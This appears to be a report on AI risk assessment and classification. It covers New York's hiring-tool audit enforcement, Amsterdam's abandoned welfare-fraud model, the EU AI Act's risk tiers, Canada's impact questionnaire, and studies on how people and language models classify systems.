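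In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

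Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline advised one test caller to complain to the employer in question. Both write for DCI, a consultancy that conducts bias audits under the law and so has an interest in stricter enforcement. They say the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results.

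The difference between one problem and 17 is good evidence that DCWP's checks were superficial, but it doesn't tell us about employers that published no audits, because the 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits. The 17 problems are only potential violations, and DCWP would not commit to fully investigating all of them.

The department responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is a weak defence, because the department relies mainly on complaints and three-quarters of the test calls were misdirected. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It cited limited resources, but these may be less of an obstacle now that it has gained money and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don't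 Try This in New York City* (2026).

### What Amsterdam checked before its pilot

Amsterdam's welfare model had a far more thorough assessment than any of the New York tools needed. The city began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019 to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, so wrongly flagging an applicant can do harm even if the applicant eventually receives the money. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it did.

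Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished magazine investigation, describes the precautions. Smart Check used 15 characteristics of each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes welfare recipients, persuaded the city to drop some of the variables, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the whole experiment.

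The city then ran the model on about eleven months of recent applications. Experts rechecked the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

How biased the model was depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version:

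| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against Dutch applicants by the last measure and against non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose to measure bias by the share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

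No correction could have made the groups equal on every measure. The share of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged equals the share wrongly flagged among those who need no investigation, multiplied by the proportion of the group who need none. In these data, that proportion was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for the others. Because the proportions differ, the groups can't be equal on both measures unless the model wrongly flags no one.

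To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted when it trained the model. It gave more weight to people with a Western nationality whose applications had deserved investigation, and to people without one whose applications had not. It gave less weight to everyone else. Afterwards the two nationality groups had almost the same share of false positives. The city stated in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better than staff at recognising which applications to investigate.

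### What went wrong in the live pilot

The pilot ran from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, and the model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Both biases were the reverse of those in the first test. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the aim was to flag fewer, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

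Lighthouse Reports traces part of the problem to the training data. More than half of the past cases in it had deserved investigation, whereas the caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The model was therefore likely to flag too many people, which the city could have corrected by raising the risk score required for a flag. But the mix of cases in the training data would not explain why the bias changed direction.

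Chance may explain part of the gap. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. Even if it treated both sexes alike, a gap of 22% or more, in either direction, would appear about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, a gap that large would appear about one time in thirty. The pilot is strong evidence that the correction had not reliably solved the problem, but weaker evidence that the model had a lasting bias against women.

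Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to test and improve the model. But he could not rule out that it discriminated, and further tests could have had real consequences for applicants. Rutger Groot Wassink, who oversaw social affairs in the city government, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed "enormous bias".

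Amsterdam did more before deployment than most organisations are likely to do, but it was not enough. Early tests found a serious bias, and the correction worked on the data the city had. The city could learn only from live use whether the correction would work on new applications. Because it kept checking errors by group after the model went live, it found within a few months that the correction did not work. A single case cannot show how often such corrections fail, but it is a good reason to keep assessing a system after it passes its tests.

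The journalists' evidence has limits too. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the tests that Lighthouse Reports designed and returned only totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, although the overall findings were the same. The two published accounts also differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced them, which would rule out directly comparing its biases with theirs on those applications.

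### Who should check, and how often

People who assess their own product have a reason to be lenient. A software company that finds a serious problem in its hiring tool may have to delay a sale. Independent review is the usual answer, and some evidence supports it. The Comptroller's staff found many more potential problems than DCWP had. In Amsterdam, the journalists discovered that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, something the city had never checked.

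Every audit under Local Law 144 is supposed to be independent, but Gerchick and colleagues found audits with random scores or with data missing for most applicants. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Auditors often depend on employers and software companies for their data, so an outsider may learn less than an insider with better data. Amsterdam's own staff found the bias against migrants, whereas Deloitte had approved the project. The evidence supports independent reviewers who can choose their own tests and get the data for them, rather than independence alone.

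Gerchick and colleagues and the Comptroller could find faults in the audits only because employers had published them. The benefit of publication to job applicants is much less clear. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports they read explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply, and they could not tell whether the law had reduced discrimination. Mandatory publication also gives employers a reason to decide that the law does not cover them. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers submit every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place. That would stop employers from quietly replacing old results, but it would not reveal which employers had wrongly decided that they were exempt.

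Amsterdam's pilot is the best evidence for repeating assessments, since a single assessment in early 2023 would have approved the model. A legal duty to repeat assessments does not guarantee that later reports will be available or use new data. Local Law 144 requires a new audit every year, yet Gerchick and colleagues could find follow-up reports from 2024 for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of these appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports. If so, they could not have detected any change in how the tool treated applicants.

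### Harms without a number, and the office around the model

Better statistics do less to answer Kaminski's objection that some harms are difficult to measure. Amsterdam's chosen measure counted wrongly flagged applicants but didn't reflect how distressing it is when an investigator visits someone's home unannounced. It also couldn't settle whether the city should be scoring welfare applicants at all. The Participation Council raised that question, pointing out that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent and calling the use of the algorithm "disproportionate".

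This is evidence that consultation can raise concerns that a bias test leaves out. The council's comments also led the city to remove age and other variables from the model. But the city rejected the council's main request and went ahead, so the case doesn't show that consultation prevents harm. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, said the council had opposed the pilot partly because it might discriminate.

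A related objection is that assessors concentrate on the model and neglect the institution that uses it. Smart Check cost the city roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, recalled discussing with a colleague what else the money could have paid for, such as more staff to deal with people in person. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. An assessor who only compared error rates between groups would not consider either question.

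One response is to assess the existing process as well as the model. Amsterdam did this, which is rare, and found that its caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others. When the city abandoned Smart Check, it went back to those caseworkers. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. The furniture retailer could make the same mistake if it rejected the hiring tool for overlooking qualified women without checking how many its recruiters overlook.

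## Sorting AI systems into risk levels by law

Amsterdam worked on a single welfare model for about four years before abandoning it. Lawmakers cannot require that much work on every AI system, including spam filters, so several governments reserve their demanding rules for systems at the higher risk levels.

Governments assign risk levels to AI systems in two ways. The European Union bases a system's level on whether its use appears on a list, while Canada's federal government bases it on the total points from a questionnaire. A list classifies a system mainly by its purpose, but a questionnaire can also cover how the system works and what protects the people it affects.

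### Banned practices and the two routes to high risk

The European Commission's web page *AI Act* describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. Article 5 of the law bans practices that pose an unacceptable risk. Eight bans took effect in February 2025. They cover harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, predicting whether an individual will commit a crime, building face databases by indiscriminate scraping, recognising emotions at work or in education, deducing certain protected characteristics from biometric data, and identifying people remotely in real time in public for law enforcement. Most of the bans have exceptions or conditions.

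The 2026 amendments added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the ban covers systems designed for this purpose, as well as general image generators if such images are foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against them.

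High-risk systems are legal, but their providers and deployers have extra duties, such as the risk management that Article 9 requires. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

Article 6(1) covers AI in products that fall under the European safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. The AI is high-risk if it is such a product itself or a safety component of one, and if the product needs a safety check by an outside body before sale. Most smart home appliances don't meet both conditions, so they are not high-risk.

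Whether AI is a safety component can depend on what happens when it fails. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The AI is a safety component if its failure could cause an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning, even though saving energy is not a safety function. AI that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would lead to a cold room or a higher bill. The amendments have since added a similar distinction to the Act. They also moved machinery to a different part of Annex I, and Orrick notes that this reduces the number of duties for AI in machines.

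Article 6(2) covers stand-alone systems, such as the hiring tool. Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The annex names particular uses within each area, and only those uses count as high-risk under this article. For example, the European Commission counts software that rates a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not software that rates companies from their balance sheets. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add a use only if it is at least as risky as those already listed.

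### Transparency duties and the dispute over "limited risk"

Article 50 requires certain systems to be identified as AI. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the Act published under the Act's own title, gives the example of chatbots, which people might mistake for humans. Systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark their output as artificial. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. Piñeiro (2026) reports in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the Commission issued guidelines on them two weeks earlier. Generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output.

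The Commission's web page calls this level "limited risk", but Gasiola and colleagues count only three levels (unacceptable, high and minimal) and cite legal scholars who deny that limited risk is a distinct one. Their own summary of the Act nonetheless mentions systems "with high or limited risk". The introduction to the Act treats the systems under Article 50 as a third category.

The case against treating the transparency duties in Article 50 as a separate risk level is fairly strong, because a system can have these duties and be high-risk at the same time. A chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers is high-risk under Annex III, and it must also tell applicants that they are talking to a machine. It seems more accurate to treat Article 50 as a separate check that providers must make for every system, whatever its risk level. The disagreement is mostly about labels,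 but the familiar picture of a four-layer pyramid could lead a provider to stop reading once it finds its product in one layer.

The Act classifies all other systems as minimal risk and only encourages voluntary codes of conduct for them. Gasiola and colleagues describe this as a decision to accept the remaining risk because the burden of regulating these systems would outweigh the benefits. Other laws still apply, so an employer cannot lawfully use a minimal-risk system to discriminate.

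### Exceptions for minor tasks, and their limit

Some systems serve a use on the Annex III list but contribute little to the decision. Article 6(3) lets the provider exempt such a system if it meets at least one of four conditions. The European Commission gives examples of each:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for |
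| It improves the result of work a person has finished | Flagging contradictions in a completed document |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Finding inconsistencies in a teacher's grading |
| It prepares for an assessment | Showing an official the legal provisions relevant to a claim |

The Commission interprets all four exceptions narrowly. Sorting visa documents into folders is procedural, but labelling them "useful" or "less useful" is not, because the label could affect the official's judgement. Providers also cannot qualify for an exception by dividing a product into parts. Suppose the software company splits the hiring tool into one program that extracts skills from applications, another that compares them with the job description, and a third that sorts the results. Even if one of the three would qualify for an exception alone, the Commission would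 classify them together as one system. It applies the same principle to AI agents that work together.

No system that profiles people can qualify for any of the exceptions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as work performance, health or reliability. The person profiled need not be the one the decision is about. In one of the Commission's examples, software looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions, a task that could qualify for an exception. But the software also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it profiles them and stays high-risk.

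The provider decides for itself whether an exception applies. It must document its reasons and register the system in a European database, where customers can look it up. Market surveillance authorities can review the decision, order the provider to correct it, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

It is less clear how much the provider has to assess. Gasiola and colleagues read Article 6(3) as requiring a concrete assessment of whether the system poses a significant risk, and treat the four conditions as indications that it does not. Under the Commission's draft, the provider checks only the four conditions and does not assess risk separately. On this reading, a provider could not exempt a ranking tool by showing that it hardly ever makes mistakes. That removes one opportunity for what Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking", since there is no probability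 to manipulate. But a badly made procedural tool can also be exempt, and the Commission concedes that some risk may remain.

### How the intended purpose decides the level

The provider states the system's intended purpose, and the system is classified before it goes on sale, so its risk level cannot depend on how customers later use it. According to the European Commission, a provider also cannot lower the level simply by requiring a person to check the results, because that does not change the system's purpose. High-risk systems must have human oversight anyway.

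Providers could avoid a high-risk classification under this approach by describing their products vaguely or disclaiming high-risk uses. The European Commission's draft therefore counts high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude them, especially when those uses are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote the excluded use.

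Suppose a company sells an AI office assistant "for any task" but forbids customers to use it for recruitment. If the company's website also has a video of the assistant sorting job applications, the Commission would consider the product high-risk. The Commission probably would not if the company advertised the assistant only for writing letters and excluded recruitment in every document.

Read strictly, this rule would make almost any general chatbot high-risk unless its provider clearly excluded every use in Annex III. That is a broad reading of a definition that refers to the use "intended by the provider", and a court might not accept it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

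The guidelines are also still a draft, which the European Commission published for comment on 19 May 2026. In its guide *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the software vendor Secure Privacy expected the final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not seem to have adopted it by early December. Uuk's list of the latest official developments in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), dated 24 November, does not include the guidelines.

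A customer can also change a system's risk level. Suppose the furniture retailer, instead of buying the hiring tool, ranks applicants with an office assistant whose provider has properly excluded recruitment from its intended uses. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. The retailer could then be responsible for the whole risk management system required by Article 9.

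### When the high-risk rules start to apply

The original Act would have applied its high-risk rules to stand-alone systems from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. The amendments, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements, which makes compliance much easier to plan. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

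According to Orrick, a stand-alone system that reaches the European market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. If the software company starts selling the hiring tool in mid-2027 and leaves it largely unchanged, the retailer could use it for years without any of the high-risk duties applying. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a city council, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't been modified. The size of this gap will depend on which software updates count as substantial modifications.

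### The hiring tool, question by question

Six questions determine how the Act treats the hiring tool:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Yes | It infers from past records how to rank applicants |
| Does Article 5 ban it? | No | No ban covers the ranking of written applications |
| Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one? | No | Annex I contains no law on recruitment software |
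| Does Annex III list its use? | Yes | The list includes filtering applications and evaluating candidates |
| Does an exception apply? | No | It ranks applicants, and it profiles them |
| Does Article 50 apply? | Not at present | Applicants do not interact with it, and it generates no content |

The tool is therefore clearly high-risk. The European Commission's first example of high-risk recruitment software is a system that ranks candidates for recruiters. The recruiters in that example can overrule the ranking, but the system is still high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. Even if the software company persuaded an authority that its own tool's ranking was only preparatory, the tool would remain high-risk because it uses personal data to predict how well someone would do a job.

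If the software company added a chatbot to answer applicants' questions, Article 50 would also apply. If it added a feature that inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews, that feature would probably fall under the ban on emotion recognition at work.

Other recruitment software falls into a lower risk level. The Commission would exempt software that schedules interviews, checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register, or organises applications in a database that recruiters can search. The searchable database is a borderline case, because search results must appear in some order, and a recruiter who reads only the first page is relying on something very like a ranking.

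Software that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter supplies the required skills and the software only turns them into text. If the software chooses the requirements itself, it is high-risk, since a badly chosen requirement can exclude people before they apply.

A system's classification also depends on who controls it. A tool that ranks vacancies for a job seeker is outside the high-risk list, but an employment agency's system that suggests vacancies to job seekers is high-risk, even though a bad recommendation from either could make the job seeker miss the same opportunity. The Commission treats them differently because the job seeker chooses to use the ranking tool, and it works outside the employer's selection process.

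### Canada's questionnaire and its arithmetic

Canada's federal government classifies its own systems by points. Since 2020, the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that sets management rules for departments, has required them to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using an automated system to make or support administrative decisions, and to publish the results. These rules would not apply to the furniture retailer. They would probably apply to a federal department that used the hiring tool, because the Treasury Board extended them to the government's internal services in 2023.

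By 2025 the questionnaire had 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The risk questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the decision, its impact and the data. Examples include whether the people affected are particularly vulnerable and whether the effects of a decision are reversible. The questions about measures cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy.

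The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw score. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, determines the level:

| Level | Share of maximum score | Expert review | Who may make the final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system alone | None |
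| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system alone | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | Only a person | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | Only a person | Treasury Board |

The duties to explain decisions and train staff also become stricter at higher levels.

Suppose, with round numbers in place of the real maximums, that a department can score up to 200 points for risk and 80 for mitigation. Its version of the hiring tool scores 110 for risk, which is 55% of the maximum and puts it at level III. The department has 64 mitigation points, exactly 80%, so it can make the deduction:

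110 × 0.85 = 93.5, and 93.5 / 200 ≈ 47%

The tool drops to level II. With 63 mitigation points, one fewer, it would have stayed at level III, where a person has to make the final decision about each applicant. This is strange because the department could earn that point with better paperwork on privacy, which is a poor substitute for someone reading the application.

The deduction changes the level only for systems near the bottom of a range. A system with a raw score of 60% could fall no lower than 51%, which is still level III. Good safeguards therefore cannot bring a very risky system down to the lowest level, but many departments that adopt them still have the same duties.

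The questionnaire uses more information than the European list. It can distinguish two systems with the same purpose if one affects vulnerable people or makes irreversible decisions. But someone has to answer more than a hundred questions, and the answers depend on the project team's judgement. The European classification of the hiring tool needed six answers, most of them obvious.

### Averages and the worst factor

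A points system can also hide a single serious problem, as the University of California's AI Council warned about use assessments. In the Canadian example, a question worth four points accounts for only 2% of the 200 available, so even the worst answer to it will not change the level unless the total is close to a boundary.

One alternative is to classify a system by its worst factor. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) proposes this for AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with some independence. ARC is a voluntary method for organisations that build their own agents and has no legal force. Assessors score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how closely people supervise it, how sensitive its data are, and whether anyone can undo its actions. A score of 3 on any dimension makes the agent high-risk, whatever its average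 score. Full autonomy, where the user can only watch, also makes it high-risk.

Suppose the software company builds two agents. Agent A finds applicants' files for recruiters. It scores 3 on data sensitivity, because the law specially protects some of the data, and 1 on every other dimension. Agent B works across several of the employer's systems and scores 2 on every dimension.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
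|---|---|---|
| Scores | Eleven 1s and one 3 | Twelve 2s |
| Average | 1.17 | 2.00 |
| Highest score | 3 | 2 |
| Level under ARC | High | Medium |

Agent B is much riskier by the average score, while agent A is riskier under ARC. ARC's ranking is safer if the one high score represents a disaster that nothing else can offset. But ARC ignores how moderate risks can add up. Agent B may well be more dangerous, because it has moderate access to data, moderate freedom to act and effects that people can only partly undo.

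Rating each system by its worst factor may also put too many at the highest level. If each of the twelve dimensions had a 10% chance of scoring 3, independently of the others, about 72% of agents would be high-risk (1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 0.72). The real share would be lower if scores are correlated, which they probably are, since an agent with wide access to systems is likely to have sensitive data too. Still, ARC gives a 3 to any agent with long-term memory and to any whose failures could affect the public, which must include many customer service agents. If most agents are at the highest level, the classification doesn't help an organisation decide which to examine first.

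Under Liu and colleagues' published rules, the average never separates low risk from medium risk, although they say they keep it for that purpose. An agent is low-risk only if every score is 1, which makes the average 1 too, and any score of 2 makes it at least medium-risk whatever the average. They illustrate the framework with an example but do not test whether agents at higher levels cause more harm.

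The European list also, in effect, classifies a system by its worst factor. One listed use is enough to make a system high-risk, even if it has ten harmless uses. Because lawmakers chose the uses in advance, they could limit how many systems would be affected, which a general scoring rule cannot guarantee.

### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado's 2024 AI law was the first comprehensive one in an American state. It classifies a system as high-risk if it plays a substantial part in a "consequential decision" about education, employment, financial or government services, healthcare, housing, insurance or legal services. The list resembles Annex III, but the classification depends on what the system contributes to actual decisions. The retailer's system would be high-risk because the retailer bases its shortlist only on the ranking, but the same software might not be high-risk for an employer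 that glanced at the ranking after choosing its shortlist.

Colorado's law focuses on discrimination. It requires impact assessments, notice to the people affected and a chance to appeal, though some deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees are exempt from some of these requirements. Each violation can cost up to $20,000. Legislators postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026 after failing to agree on a larger revision, and in April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block the law. The 2024 text still shows how a state can define high risk, but because of these disputes it is a less reliable guide to what Colorado employers have to do now.

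South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Its main category is "high-impact" AI, which covers systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as healthcare, energy, transport, loans and hiring. The hiring tool would very probably qualify. Providers of high-impact systems must manage risks, arrange human oversight and be able to explain results as far as technically possible. The Act also requires telling users about generative AI, much as Article 50 does, but it has no list of banned practices.

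A Korean company can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm whether its AI system is high-impact. In Europe, the provider has to decide first, and the authority may disagree later. The Korean procedure gives companies more certainty, although it could become slow if many of them used it. Korea's penalties are light, with a maximum administrative fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

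### What classification does well

The main advantage of a legal list is that companies can predict how their systems will be classified. Before writing any code, the software company can know that its hiring tool will be high-risk and can budget for testing and documentation. The classification is also the same in every EU member state, whereas a use assessment can give a different result at each employer.

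Classifying a system also takes little work. The retailer's use assessment needed 200 test applications and two recruiters to read them. Classifying the tool under the European list requires only its documentation and someone who knows the Act. Difficult cases will need a lawyer, but most systems are easy to classify, including a spam filter at a company that also hires people.

Classifying systems first leaves more time for assessing the high-risk ones. Suppose a large organisation has 200 AI systems, and a full assessment takes 100 hours while classification takes three. Assessing every system would take 20,000 hours. If classification shows that 20 systems are high-risk, classifying all 200 and assessing those 20 would take 600 + 2,000 = 2,600 hours. The organisation could use the hours it saved to repeat each of the 20 assessments eight times. In Amsterdam, a repeated test revealed the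 new bias.

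## How consistently systems are sorted

A legal list makes classification predictable only if different people applying it give the same system the same risk level. Nobody could test this when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. To estimate costs, the Commission roughly assumed in its impact assessment that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, but lawmakers had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses.

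### How many systems are high-risk

The German non-profit appliedAI has since sorted real products twice, and both times the high-risk share was above the Commission's range. Its first study, *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), applied draft versions of the law to 106 AI systems. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and left 40% unclear, so the actual high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

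The second study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), covers 628 German AI start-ups and uses the final text of the Act. The researchers could not classify 69. Of the other 559 start-ups, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk, 147 had only transparency duties, 270 were low-risk and none had a banned product.

| | 2023 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 106 AI systems | 628 start-ups |
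| Rules | Drafts of the Act | Final Act, before the draft guidelines |
| High-risk | 18% | 23% |
| Unclear | 40% | 11% |
| Possible range for high-risk | 18–58% | 23–34% |

The 2026 percentages are lower here than in the study's headline because they include the 69 unclear start-ups. The clearer final text may partly explain the smaller share of unclear cases, but the two samples are too different to be sure.

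The Commission forecast the share of applications that would be high-risk, not the share of start-ups, so neither result refutes it. The 628 start-ups offered 2,451 uses of AI, or about four each, and the 2026 study classified each start-up by its riskiest use. Suppose every start-up has four uses, and each use independently has a 7% chance of being high-risk, which is within the Commission's range. About 25% of start-ups (1 − 0.93^4) would then have at least one high-risk use. The real share of high-risk uses is probably higher than 7%, because a company with one high-risk use, such as a recruitment product, is likely to have another.

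The researchers also ignored the exceptions for minor tasks in Article 6(3) because there was no official guidance on them yet, so their high-risk share is too high. They relied on company websites, which are often vague, and the resulting errors could make the share too high or too low. For example, one start-up sold software that predicts the condition of lithium-ion batteries. This software could be high-risk if it performed a safety function, but the researchers could not tell from the public description whether it did. The sample contains only young companies with AI at the core of their business, so it excludes ordinary firms that use AI for tasks such as filtering spam and forecasting sales.

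The appliedAI Institute for Europe concludes that the 5% to 15% estimate does not apply to German AI start-ups. That is a fair conclusion about companies, and it matters to the authorities that will have to advise and inspect them, but it doesn't show how many AI applications are high-risk.

### How accurate the AI-assisted sorting was

The 2026 study used AI for the first round of classification. A language model with web search collected the start-ups' uses, and five models from different companies then voted on the risk level of each use. Two human reviewers checked the results independently, discussed any disagreements and corrected the level where they thought the models were wrong. The models' level matched the final one for 501 of the 559 start-ups (89.6%).

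Accuracy alone does not show what kind of mistakes a classifier makes, so researchers usually also report precision and recall. Precision is the share of systems labelled high-risk that are high-risk, so it is low when many of those labels are false positives. Recall is the share of high-risk systems that the classifier labels as such, so it is low when the classifier misses many of them (false negatives).

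The models labelled 197 start-ups as high-risk, and the reviewers agreed with 142 of those labels. Precision was therefore 142/197, or 72%. The reviewers found no high-risk start-up that the models had missed, so recall was 142/142, or 100%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.72 × 1 / (0.72 + 1) ≈ 0.84

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A program that labelled all 559 start-ups high-risk would also have a recall of 100%, but its precision would be 25% and its F1 about 0.41.

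Without the reviewers, the study would have reported that 35% of start-ups were high-risk instead of 25%. That 10-point difference is as large as the range in the Commission's forecast, so such estimates depend heavily on human checking.

The perfect recall is less convincing than it looks because the reviewers saw the models' answers, with written justifications, before giving their own. To find a high-risk start-up that the models missed, a reviewer would have had to reject a plausible explanation of why it was low-risk. The institute chose not to use stronger methods because it wanted a rough map of the sector. In a better test, the reviewers would have classified some start-ups before seeing the models' answers.

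### Where practitioners get stuck

Companies will mostly have to classify their own products, often without a lawyer's help. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) studied how 78 employees of a global company classified AI systems with a web tool. The employees answered a series of questions based on the Act, and the tool assigned a risk level from their answers. Eleven employees used it under observation, each with a real system from their own work, and the other 67 used it alone.

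Of those 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the question of whether another EU product law covers the system and requires a check by an outside body. Answering it can take detailed knowledge of 20 laws. The software company that sells the hiring tool would have no trouble, because none of these laws covers recruitment software, but a manufacturer that adds AI to a factory robot might well need a specialist.

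In the second phase of the study, Schnitzer and colleagues recorded what the 67 employees clicked on and asked them about their experience, but did not compare their classifications with correct answers. The results therefore show how difficult the employees found the task, which may not match how accurately they did it. For instance, the AI Act defines "safety component" differently from the EU's Machinery Regulation. An engineer who knows the older definition could apply it confidently and misclassify a system without noticing.

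Employees did make some mistakes in the observed sessions, although there is no count of them. When answering the tool's questions about banned practices, several employees considered how someone might misuse their system instead of its intended purpose, which often led them to the wrong risk level. Better wording can prevent that kind of error, but it helps less when the answer depends on another law.

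The employees used definitions and examples most. Only about 9% clicked to see an expert's contact details, but in the questionnaire the employees rated access to an expert as very helpful. A company could therefore let staff classify simple systems with a tool and have its lawyers handle the few that raise hard questions, though staff may not always recognise a hard question.

### How well language models classify

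In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) built a test of whether software can identify an AI system's risk level from a short description. They had a language model write 339 descriptions, each to fit a particular level, which then served as the correct answer. To demonstrate the test, they ran it on a program that looks up relevant articles of the AI Act and passes them to a small language model from Mistral.

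| Level | Descriptions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Limited | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Minimal | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The program missed about ten of the 86 high-risk systems. It did much worse at separating limited from minimal risk, recognising only about 29 of the 99 minimal-risk systems. Judging by the figures, it labelled most of the other 70 as limited-risk. A company that trusted it might add an unnecessary AI notice to its product, which is a much less serious mistake than overlooking a high-risk system.

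The model may not be the only source of this confusion. Limited risk is arguably not a separate level, and Davvetas and colleagues defined it by Article 10 as well as by the transparency duties in Article 50. Article 10 is a strange criterion for systems that are not high-risk, because it sets data requirements for high-risk systems.

The good scores at the upper levels may be too optimistic, because the descriptions closely follow the law. One prohibited system, for example, is described as using hidden audio to nudge shoppers towards expensive products without their conscious awareness, and no company would advertise its product that way. In practice, a classifier has to work from websites and manuals, which often leave out the decisive fact, as the start-up study found.

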